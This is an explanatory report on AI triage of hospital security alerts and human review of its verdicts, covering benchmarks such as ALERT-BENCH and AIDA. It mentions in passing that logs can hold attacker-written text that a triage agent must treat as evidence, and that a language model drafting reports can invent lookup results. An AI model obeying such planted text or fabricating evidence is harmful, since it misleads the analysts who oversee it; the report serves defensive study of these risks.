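# Human oversight of AI security alerts in hospitals

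## Security alerts, AI triage and human review in a hospital

Hospitals use software to monitor their computers, networks and user accounts for signs of intrusion. When activity matches a suspicious pattern, the software issues an alert. The security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or contracted team that monitors an organisation's systems, then decides whether the alert matters. Most alerts have harmless causes, and they usually far outnumber what a small team can examine carefully. Hospitals have therefore begun to use AI to sort alerts, explain them and propose responses, with a person reviewing the result.

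Jason Taule, head of security at the Maryland health system Luminis Health, described its alert volume in HealthTech's *Healthcare Security Operations Center* (2026). Luminis had about 500 alerts a month, then 5,000 after it upgraded its firewalls, then about 50,000 security events a month, or more than one a minute, once it used AI. AI can evidently increase the number of events as well as sort them.

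This section covers AI that defends the hospital. Securing the AI tools that clinicians and office staff use, such as a program that drafts medical notes, is a separate job. The US Health Sector Coordinating Council likewise gives cyber operations and defence their own workstream in *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025). Hospitals are struggling to secure the tools their staff use, and *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) reports a security firm's finding that providers do too little to make sure those tools work properly.

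### The path of one alert

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, at three in the morning, a server that stores X-rays and scans starts sending data to an address outside the hospital, which it does not normally do. *Technical Volume 2* (2023), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cybersecurity guide for medium and large healthcare organisations, lists outbound transfers from servers that do not usually make them among the events a hospital should be ready to detect. A network monitoring tool with a rule for such transfers raises an alert, which joins a queue in the SIEM (security information and event management) system. The SIEM collects logs from firewalls, login servers, email filters and other sources and lets analysts search them.

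An analyst picks up the alert for triage, the first decision on an alert. The analyst can dismiss it, closing it without further investigation, or escalate it to someone who will investigate further. To decide, the analyst looks up the machine and the outside address, checks who logged in shortly before, and searches for other machines doing the same thing. These steps are usually set out in a playbook, the written procedure for that type of alert. In this case, the maintenance calendar shows that the manufacturer had booked a remote update for three o'clock, and the address belongs to the manufacturer. The analyst writes a line of explanation and dismisses the alert.

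Security staff call this a benign trigger, meaning that the rule worked as designed but the activity was legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, studied 21 security practitioners in depth and found that they attributed most of their supposed false alarms to benign triggers. The study was not specific to hospitals. Deleting the rule would be a poor remedy, because the same transfer with no entry in the calendar could be a thief copying patient scans. Staff need local knowledge that the alert does not contain to tell the two cases apart.

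If the calendar had been empty, the analyst would have escalated the alert. SOCs commonly divide their staff into tiers: tier 1 does the triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attackers (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*). If the investigation confirms an attack, the next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating the server or disabling an account. HHS notes that containment sometimes requires shutting systems down, which in a hospital may interrupt a patient's care.

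At tier 1, wrongly dismissing an alert is a worse mistake than escalating one needlessly. A needless escalation takes up some of a colleague's time. But Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a wrongly dismissed alert may get no further review, so the attack continues with nobody looking for it.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

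AI triage means using machine learning or a language model to do some or all of the tier-1 work of investigating, ranking, dismissing or escalating alerts. The verdict is the AI's judgement that an alert is benign, uncertain or malicious, and the recommendation is the action it proposes. One can be wrong when the other is right. For example, an AI may correctly judge that a server is under attack but wrongly recommend unplugging it.

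The table shows invented results for 1,000 alerts, 10 of them from real attacks. An uncertain verdict sends the alert to a person, so it counts as an escalation.

| | AI escalates | AI dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from a real attack | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Alert with a harmless cause | 40 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

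Recall is the share of attack alerts that the AI escalates, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of attack alerts it doesn't escalate, here 20%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that come from attacks, here 8 of 48, or about 17%. Analysts also call the detection tool's own harmless alerts "false positives", which is a different count and here includes all 990 of them.

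Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging AI triage. The AI in the table classifies 95.8% of alerts correctly, but a program that dismissed every alert would classify 99% correctly and miss every attack.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

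The false-positive rate in this formula is the share of harmless alerts that the AI escalates, 40 of 990 or about 4%. The table's base rate of 1% is high. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts of one working SOC outside healthcare in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, and Ndichu and colleagues report the result as about 0.01% of daily alerts linked to true attacks. At that base rate, with the AI's detection and false-positive rates unchanged, precision falls to about 0.2%, or some 500 escalations for each real attack. Almost every escalation a reviewer sees is then a false alarm. This is one way alert fatigue develops, the loss of attention that follows long exposure to unimportant alerts.

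### Three kinds of AI

Products sold as "AI for the SOC" differ a good deal in what they do, and so in what a reviewer has to check.

An anomaly-scoring model learns from past data what normal activity looks like, then scores new activity by how far it departs from that. HHS describes a common form, user and entity behaviour analytics, which builds a profile of each user and device and raises an alert when, for example, an account downloads an unusual number of records. Patient-record systems suit this method because they keep detailed access logs that hospitals often leave unexamined. Some scoring models create alerts this way, and others rank existing alerts. In both uses the procedure is fixed in advance. The model scores the scan server's transfer from the inputs its designers chose, and it will not retrieve the maintenance calendar if that is not among them.

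A language model can instead assist an analyst. It condenses pages of log entries into a paragraph, answers questions or drafts a playbook, while the analyst investigates and decides.

An agent is a language model with access to tools, typically searches of the SIEM, that chooses what to look up next based on what it has found. Eilertsen (2026) built a compact example in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. Prewritten queries give an overview of the available logs, and the language model uses that overview to choose further queries, extracts the raw evidence from the results and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were significantly more accurate than the same model's verdicts without this procedure. Tsegai and colleagues set a harder task, in which each agent starts from a single alert and has to find everything else by searching a live SIEM. Their agents missed between 3% and 70%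 of attack alerts, depending on how the designers had organised the investigation.

Whether an agent may also act depends on the permissions that the hospital or vendor gives it. The prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) could only read data, and the system logged all its decisions. It was tested on six synthetic alerts, so it illustrates a design but provides little evidence about performance. The prototype could still decide to close an alert, which ends the inquiry. Closing an alert is easy to overlook as an action because it requires no control over any machine.

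SOCs have adopted AI faster than they have set procedures for using it. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) drew on 444 respondents, with cybersecurity firms, banks, technology companies and governments as the largest groups. It found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. In the other SOCs that use AI, each analyst presumably decides how much weight to give a verdict.

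### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve the AI's decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts first, and a person supervises and can stop or reverse the action. Suppose the AI concludes that the scan server is leaking data and should be isolated. In the first arrangement, the server stays connected until an analyst agrees, which may take twenty minutes if the analyst is busy. In the second, the AI disconnects the server immediately, and the analyst must notice if this was a mistake and reconnect it.

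Usage in the field is looser than this. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) treats "human in the loop" as a scale from full human control to "human out of the loop", with human involvement falling as the AI's autonomy rises. On-the-loop supervision sits in the middle, with automated playbooks handling routine responses and analysts stepping in on complex cases. The paper warns that insisting on full human control everywhere creates bottlenecks.

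A hospital can mix these arrangements, and many products make this easy. A SOC might require approval for every containment action but let the AI dismiss alerts unaided. A manager could sincerely describe that SOC as keeping a human in the loop, but for dismissals the human is on the loop only if somebody reviews the alerts the AI closed. An override is a human decision that replaces the AI's verdict or recommendation. It can treat an alert as more or less serious than the AI did, but staff can't override a dismissal unless they see it.

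### What is different about a hospital

Medical devices stay in use much longer than ordinary IT equipment. HHS gives ordinary IT equipment a life of two to four years and says that medical devices can last beyond 15; in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Sher Baig, who runs the security company Cyber Salus, gives a range of 15 to 20 years. Hospitals also have many of these devices. HHS counts 5 to 14 per bed, and *The Role of the Organization in Promoting Information Security–Related Behavior* cites an average of 25,150 active medical devices in large German university hospitals, about 4,500 of them on a network. Before technicians install a security patch on a medical device, they must establish that the patch leaves its clinical function intact. Many devices cannot run protective software. Even an active scan, in which a security tool sends queries to a device to identify it,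 can disrupt a machine that is attached to a patient.

When an alert involves a medical device, both the analyst and the AI may lack evidence. Security software on an office laptop can record which programs ran and who started them. An old infusion pump may leave no record except its network traffic, and only if someone is capturing it. In the 2025 SANS survey, as reported by CXO Insight ME, 85% of SOC analysts across all sectors named alerts from endpoints, such as laptops and servers, as their main trigger for a response. A pump that cannot run the security software will never produce one of these alerts. In the 2026 survey, only 45% of SOCs even partly monitored non-traditional equipment, such as industrial controls and internet-connected devices. An AI agent that searches the SIEM for the pump's recent activity may well find nothing, possibly because nobody recorded it.

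Logins are harder to interpret too. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven explains in Help Net Security's *If you can’t patch a medical device, change everything around it* that hospitals relax some controls because delay can affect care. Ward workstations stay logged in for an entire shift, so the account name in a log is weak evidence of who was at the keyboard. Hospitals also provide "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record in an emergency and is audited afterwards. A doctor who opens the file of a patient on another ward could be answering an emergency call or prying, and an intruder with the doctor's password would leave much the same log entry. Time of day is a less useful clue than in an ordinary office because people work in hospitals all night.

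HHS says medium-sized healthcare organisations rarely have their own round-the-clock security operations centre, though it strongly recommends that medium and large ones staff for it. Money is a large part of the reason. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, an article about the specialty that runs heart-lung machines, puts typical hospital profit margins at 1–3% and adds that security specialists can earn significantly more elsewhere. Rob Hughes, security chief at the vendor RSA, told HealthTech that a community hospital with 2,000 endpoints and few analysts "is going to drown".

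Many hospitals therefore outsource some or all of their monitoring. HHS describes full outsourcing, a fully in-house SOC and hybrids, including one in which a contractor handles tier 1 and the hospital's own staff take the escalations. Contractors operate at scale and learn from attacks on their other clients, but they know the hospital less well. HHS also warns that outside analysts often do not complete the response, so internal staff must be available to follow up. The person reading an AI verdict overnight may be a contractor who covers several hospitals and has no access to the affected hospital's maintenance calendar.

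Anomaly detection assumes that unusual activity deserves a look, but much legitimate activity in a hospital is unusual by office standards. Hughes gives the example of nurses who log in and out 15 times an hour, which would look like an attack or a fault on an accountant's machine. Preuveneers explains that a single baseline for the whole network therefore works badly, and proposes learning one for each class of device, or even each device. Old medical equipment suits this approach rather well because it is "predictably odd". It communicates with a small, fixed set of other machines over known protocols, so a pump that suddenly contacts an outside address stands out clearly from its past behavior.

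People behave less regularly than pumps, and a newly connected device, such as a monitor that a sales representative has plugged in for a trial, has no baseline. In both cases the detector can establish only that something is new. Preuveneers proposes that a human review each new activity or device, using information about shift changes and maintenance windows to help explain it, and that the detector learn from the decision. A careless dismissal can therefore teach the detector to ignore the same activity next time.

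## How AI triage reaches a verdict, and where it goes wrong

An AI agent investigates an alert much as the analyst who looked into the scan server did. It starts by reading the alert, a short record of the rule that fired, the detection tool's severity score, the machine, the time and usually a line or two of the log. Sometimes that is enough to reach a verdict. For example, a web request with the signature of a known attack tool warrants escalation whatever else is in the SIEM. The scan server's alert is not enough, because its details are only a machine, an outside address and an amount of data.

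The agent therefore has to choose searches. It might look for other alerts from the server in the previous hour, then count such transfers over the past month. It picks the search term and time window for each search. The SIEM then returns matching records, an error message or an empty list. An error means that the search did not run. An empty list could mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched the wrong hour or used a name that the SIEM does not use for that server, or that nobody collects the server's logs.

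Next the agent weighs the evidence it has gathered and decides whether to search again or stop. Logs can contain text that attackers wrote, so the agent must treat whatever it retrieves as evidence and never as instructions. When it stops, it issues a verdict with a written justification, and many products add a recommendation.

### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, to test where this process breaks down. They replayed four days of recorded activity on an enterprise network, including a multi-stage attack, into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Each agent received one alert, four kinds of search and a list of the machines on the network. It had to return a verdict of escalate or dismiss, with a justification. The test did not cover recommendations.

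The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. Nearly all of the attack alerts came from probes of a web server: 126 from attempts to guess the names of hidden pages and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. Three came from a scan for network services and two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. The largest group of harmless alerts was 433 successful logins to a mail server.

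Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all running on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and chooses each one in light of the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises its own verdict and revises it.
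- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them and revises.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the smallest share of attack alerts, at 40.4%. Self-Consistency missed 54.2% and CoVe missed 70.2%. More computing did not lead to better verdicts. CoVe used 33,438 tokens (the fragments of text by which AI providers bill) per alert, compared with 5,075 for Direct-Prompt.

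The five approaches did not all miss the same attacks. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five, so a SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have missed 11.6%. It would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts and paid for five investigations of every alert. Disagreement between separate investigations therefore looks like a good reason to call in a person. Self-Consistency discards this information because it takes a majority vote, which dismisses an alert that only one run in three finds suspicious.

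### Why the agents missed attacks

The most damaging error was treating an empty search as evidence that there was no attack. ReAct dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when its searches returned at least one record, and 98.6% when they returned none. For Self-Refine the figures were 37.6% and 96.2%, and for Direct-Prompt 27.6% and 80.0%. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals came from investigations that retrieved no records.

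This partly explains why ReAct did worse than Direct-Prompt even though it could search more. When their searches found records, the two escalated similar shares of attack alerts, 69.7% and 72.4%. But ReAct ended up with no records much more often, and it seldom recovered from empty searches. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two empty results.

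The habit of dismissing alerts when an investigation finds no records is hard to notice because it is usually right. Such investigations led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones, so an auditor would have agreed with about four in five dismissals. In a working SOC, where attacks make up a much smaller share of alerts than in ALERT-BENCH, the same habit would look right almost every time. Hospitals probably have more searches that find nothing than most organisations, since some of their devices leave few logs.

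Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. CoVe changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. CoVe more often turned escalations into dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

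In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records. It reread the same material, with its earlier reasoning still in view, and interpreted it differently. If a vendor advertises an AI that double-checks its findings, the hospital should ask whether the check uses any new evidence.

The agents also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating it. A careful analyst would investigate more before a dismissal, since a wrong dismissal is the worse mistake. Across the five approaches, the number of searches before a dismissal ranged from 0.86 to 1.25 times the number before an escalation. In four of the five, fewer successful searches preceded dismissals than escalations. ReAct averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. This overlaps with the problem of empty searches, because if an agent dismisses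 alerts when it finds nothing, its dismissals will have less evidence behind them.

### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among four components that share a ledger, a record of the investigation that they can add to but never rewrite.

The Strategist decides what to look for. The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the evidence for it. The Adversary then looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for gaps that could change it. Finally, the Judge either decides or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three. The Strategist, Adversary and Judge all run on the same language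 model with different instructions.

The design includes a remedy for each fault. When a search finds nothing, the system records an open gap in the ledger unless the empty result helps to establish a harmless explanation. The system replaces self-review with a review by the Adversary, which sees the alert, the evidence and the proposed verdict but not the Strategist's private reasoning, so it can't simply adopt that reasoning. The Judge may dismiss an alert only if the evidence shows a harmless cause or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

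One published investigation concerns a harmless alert about a mailbox login. The Strategist found seven successful logins to one account from one internal address within three minutes and proposed an attack verdict with a confidence of 0.95 because the pattern looked like a script. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed or external logins, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert.

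On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Attacks caused 18.0% of the alerts, so AIDA escalated close to the minimum needed to catch every attack, and only about 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. It averaged 4.79 searches before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation, and it always retrieved some records before giving a verdict on an attack alert. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. At that rate, 50,000 alerts a month, the number of events that Luminis Health reported, would cost roughly $5,500.

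The four-part design may contribute less to these striking results than the comparison suggests. Tsegai and colleagues also ran the Strategist alone on 300 of the alerts. It caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the complete system, with less than a fifth of the tokens. The Adversary and Judge reduced false alarms instead. In the full run, the Judge correctly overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts. It never overturned a proposal to dismiss a real attack, and it never ordered a second round of searches when the system ran on GPT-4.1.

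Much of the improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to come from how the Strategist works, including its instructions. These tell the model to treat dismissal as the riskier decision, to try other search terms and time windows after an empty result, and to escalate when the alert itself contains strong signs of an attack, even if the searches find nothing more. If that is right, a hospital could get a good part of the benefit by writing better instructions for a single agent. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the five original approaches never received the same instructions.

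AIDA also performed much worse outside web scanning. It caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning alerts but only one of the other five attack alerts, missing all three service scans and one of the two cases in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Tsegai and colleagues point out that five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but an intruder with administrator rights is a greater threat to a hospital than someone scanning its website.

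A second recording, with 337 alerts, included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 95% of the attack alerts, all but one of about 20. It missed that one because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and Judge accepted the dismissal because they had the same incomplete record. The Adversary can point out a gap but can't run a search, so a narrow search can mislead all three.

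The five original approaches ran only on the first recording. Both recordings come from the same family of datasets, and neither comes from a hospital. AIDA also had no access to maintenance schedules, account roles or the purpose of each machine, although Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding such sources. The maintenance calendar settled the scan server case, but AIDA as tested could not have looked it up.

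GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, which makes it old for this field. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on five open-weight models, some of them newer, which an organisation can download and run on its own machines. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert sample. Gemma4 31B caught every attack alert, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. GPT-OSS 120B, by far the largest, caught 61% of attack alerts, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Qwen3.5 9B, caught 9%. Neither a model's size nor the system built around it predicts how well it will do. If a vendor replaces the model inside a product, the hospital should therefore test the product again as if it were new.

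### Other tests of AI triage

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also splits triage among several agents, but by type of alert. One agent identifies what kind of activity the alert concerns, such as an unusual cloud login or a new user account. Specialised agents then run a set of checks for that kind of activity. For example, they check whether two logins by the same person took place more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. A final agent combines the findings and escalates the alert if any of the specialised agents would.

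The CORTEX data came from the working SOCs of several enterprises, which is an advantage over a replayed recording. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1, was 0.78 on alerts that needed action, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX also lowered the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but it raised the median time per alert from 45 seconds to 152. Wei and colleagues don't report recall separately in their main results, so the share of attacks that CORTEX missed, which is the most important number for triage, is unknown. Four of the seven researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company.

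CORTEX labels alerts with insufficient evidence "undetermined" and counts them among those that need no action. A hospital that wants uncertain alerts to reach a person would have to change that setting.

A University of Gloucestershire study, *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026), tested how well language models classify security alerts when given only the alert. The researchers set up six virtual machines, simulated attacks on them and collected 178 alerts, 104 from attacks and 74 with harmless causes. They gave each alert to eight language models with a two-sentence prompt, no examples and no way to search for more information. For comparison, they trained three conventional machine-learning programs on the same alerts. The best was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an alert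 by weighing the words in it.

| Model | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts classified as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 6.7% | 33.8% |
| Linear SVM | 10.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 44.2% | 10.8% |

Olmo 3 caught nearly all the attacks because it labeled nearly every alert an attack. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which spent 86 seconds reasoning about each alert, raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the attacks. The models differed even though they received essentially the same instructions, so a hospital can't assume that two products built on different language models will strike the same balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

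The SVM had the best F1 score and used a tiny fraction of the computing that the language models did. The comparison was not quite even, because the SVM learned from labelled alerts from the same laboratory, while the language models saw no examples. The SVM may also partly have learned to recognise the software that generated most of the simulated attacks. But a SOC that has kept its analysts' past decisions also has labelled alerts, so it should probably try an SVM before buying a language model.

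Rieger and colleagues also had the language models assign each alert a priority, and all of them did badly. GPT-4.1 rated only 47% of the high and critical alerts as high or critical, though only five alerts were critical. The scoring may partly explain the poor results, because it treated the severity level that Wazuh had assigned by rule as the correct answer. A model lost marks whenever it disagreed with Wazuh, even where an experienced analyst might have disagreed too.

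Both this study and ALERT-BENCH tested GPT-4.1, which missed 29.8% of attack alerts without searches and at least 40.4% with them in the five original approaches. The alerts in the two studies differ too much to conclude that searching did harm, but the comparison shows that access to a SIEM does not guarantee better verdicts.

Some hospitals will also object to sending logs to an outside AI provider. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which a cloud model only sorts alerts by type and smaller models on the organisation's own machines analyse them. The researchers trained the smaller models to justify each verdict in three to five short points instead of a long chain of reasoning, and they report a 40.6% reduction in response time along with higher accuracy. An analyst should be able to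 check short justifications more quickly if they include the evidence that matters.

### Deciding which alerts a person should see

No system catches every attack without escalating every alert, so somebody has to decide how suspicious an alert must be before it is escalated. That decision depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each cause.

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack. Dismissing the alert does harm only if it does, so the expected cost of dismissal is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed attack. Escalating wastes effort only if the alert is harmless, so the expected cost of escalation is (1 − p) × C_review, where C_review is the cost of a needless review. (The time spent on a real attack is work that the SOC exists to do, so it doesn't count as a cost here.) Escalation is the better choice when

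p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_review

which rearranges to

p > C_review ÷ (C_review + C_miss)

Suppose a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless review. The AI should then escalate any alert whose probability of being an attack is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. Even if it is 99% sure an alert is harmless, it should still escalate, because the remaining 1% is about ten times the threshold. This standard is much more cautious than everyday language suggests, so an analyst who reads "probably benign" in an AI's summary should remember that the alert may still need review.

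The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they look at. If they catch only half, a review prevents half as much harm, and the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. The formula can also favour dismissing an alert when the AI has learned nothing about it. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is an attack, this happens unless a miss costs about 10,000 times as much as a review. That ratio may be realistic for a hospital that could lose its patient records to ransomware.

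Some missed attacks do more harm than others, so one threshold for the whole hospital makes little sense. If a missed attack does 10,000 units of harm on the server that controls infusion pumps and 1,000 on a canteen till, a pump server alert with a 0.5% probability of attack has an expected harm of 50 units, while a till alert with a 2% probability has an expected harm of 20. The pump server alert should come first, although it is less likely to be an attack.

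Applying any such threshold requires a reliable value for p, which language models don't readily provide. AIDA's Strategist was 95% confident that seven harmless mail logins were an attack. Perhaps for this reason, Tsegai and colleagues have the Judge weigh the evidence itself and don't let it use the stated confidence as a cut-off. A threshold near 0.1% is especially hard to apply, because the AI has to distinguish a risk of one in 500 from one in 5,000. Testing whether it can do this requires thousands of alerts with known answers.

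Limited staff time also affects which alerts get reviewed. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 alerts in a day, 200 of them exceed the 0.1% threshold, and its one analyst can review 50. It makes sense to rank the alerts and review the top 50. If the fiftieth alert has p = 2%, the working threshold is 2%, twenty times what the hospital's own costs imply. The hospital is then acting as if a missed attack cost only 49 times as much as a needless review.

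The other 150 alerts wait or go unread. If their average p is 0.5%, they include an expected 0.75 attack alerts a day, for an expected loss of 750 units. Reviewing them would cost about 150 units. On these invented figures, the hospital should hire more analysts or pay a contractor for more hours, because adjusting the AI would only change which alerts go unread. A manager who sets the threshold by how many alerts the team can review has already chosen to accept this expected loss, perhaps without realizing it.

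### Learning when to defer

A program can also learn which alerts to hand over to a person, a method called learning to defer. One model classifies each alert, and a second mechanism decides whether to accept the result or pass the alert on. In a simple version, four classifiers vote, and an alert goes to an analyst unless at least three agree. This works poorly when the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, because a wrong result can still get three votes. The mechanism also doesn't change after its designers set it up, so it may keep deferring the same harmless kind of alert for months.

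Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, added human feedback to the method. Their classifiers first give each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. If the alert matches one that an analyst has already judged, the system applies the analyst's priority. Otherwise a second program either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to the analyst. This program learns by reinforcement. When it defers an alert, it gains points if the analyst corrects the priority, with more points for more serious alerts, and loses points if the analyst finds that the classifiers were right.

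They tested the system on two public network datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, in a simulation of 12 weeks with about 400 alerts an hour. A single simulated analyst had 48 minutes of each hour to review alerts, and each review took 1 to 4.5 minutes. On UNSW-NB15, the system's accuracy on critical alerts was 97.7%, compared with 84.1% for the classifiers alone and 86.4% for the voting method. As the system learned, the number of alerts it deferred to the analyst fell from 16 an hour early in the simulation to 10 an hour near the end.

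On CICIDS2017, Jalalvand and colleagues report that accuracy on critical alerts rose to 100%, from 62.4% for the classifiers and 60.0% for the voting method, a relative gain of 60–67%. But the 100% covers only the 63% of critical alerts that the system dealt with before the analyst's time ran out. The rest kept the classifiers' original priority, which was right 62.4% of the time, so accuracy across all critical alerts was about 86%, still a real improvement. Staff time was again the limit, and across all priorities the system deferred about 13 alerts an hour throughout and got to only about 10% of the alerts in this collection.

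The simulated analyst was never wrong, because its answers came from the datasets' own labels. Jalalvand and colleagues simulated the analyst because the method needs hundreds or thousands of interactions to learn, which would take too much of real analysts' time. They acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes, which the system would store and apply to later matching alerts. They suggest having several analysts review an alert before the system stores the answer, or having experts audit the stored answers regularly, but a small hospital team would struggle to do either.

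The points deserve as much scrutiny as the accuracy figures because they determine how readily the system defers alerts to an analyst. In the experiment, the system gained 9 points for deferring a critical alert that the classifiers had got wrong and lost 5 for deferring one that they had got right. If only the immediate reward counts, deferring a critical alert is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or 36%. This is the same formula as before, with a missed critical alert given less than twice the weight of a needless review. The high threshold did little harm in a simulation where the analyst had time for only a few per cent of the alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues note that users can change the values, and a hospital that adopted such a system would need to set them to reflect how serious each kind of error would be there.

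## How an analyst should check and interpret an AI verdict

When an AI agent finishes with an alert, the analyst has to decide whether to accept its verdict and recommendation. A useful review has to find the most likely errors in a few minutes, because repeating the whole investigation, though the surest check, would take as long as working without the AI.

### What analysts kept from an AI's drafts

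*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, where University of South Florida researchers watched analysts make this decision on live alerts. Two of the researchers also worked shifts there as tier-1 analysts. The team built an agent called the Companion, which ran on the SOC's own hardware, had read-only access, and drafted reports in the analysts' existing format. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the fieldwork.

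The researchers compared the Companion's drafts for 108 tickets (the SOC's files on alerts) with the reports that analysts filed. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused some or all of the draft text in 98 tickets (91%). They kept the verdict in only 72 (67%) and the recommendation in 74 (69%), so they often accepted the Companion's research but made the decision themselves.

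| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Nearly all the changes made an alert less serious, and local knowledge explains many of them. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from the internet through Cloudflare's network. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students who run their own devices. The analysts knew that a student was the likely cause on a university network, but the Companion had no tool that could provide this information. A hospital could not draw the same conclusion, because a tunnel from a ward workstation would be much harder to explain.

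In seven tickets the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues count only one of these as a clear error by the Companion. In that ticket, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion reported the malware as though it were on the machine. The other six were judgement calls, most of them about how much weight to give the clean reputation of an outside address.

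Analysts changed none of the Companion's 38 benign verdicts, so the study contains no example of an analyst catching the most dangerous error, a benign verdict on a real attack. The study can't show whether the Companion was right every time or both it and the analysts missed some attacks.

Analysts rarely used the Companion until it provided screenshots as evidence. At first it reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. They used the Companion on three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then made its tools capture a screenshot of each page they consulted, and analysts used the Companion on 105 tickets in the next nine weeks. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those tickets.

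A language model writing a report can invent a lookup result that looks exactly like a real one. But the Companion's model could not produce images, so a screenshot of a reputation service's page had to come from the page itself. An analyst could confirm the claim at a glance and attach the screenshot to the ticket as proof. A screenshot can also help an analyst notice that the agent searched in the wrong place, though it doesn't rule that out. One analyst saw from a screenshot that a search had found nothing because the Companion had included only one type of log.

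High reuse does not show that the drafts were accurate. The analysts read each draft before deciding, so their agreement was not an independent check. They also chose which alerts to give the Companion, and nobody reinvestigated the tickets afterwards. Reuse also depended heavily on layout. The researchers scored how closely each filed report matched the draft, on a scale where a report written from scratch gets about 50%. The median was 69.8% under the Companion's original instructions and 94.2% under revised instructions that changed only the report's layout.

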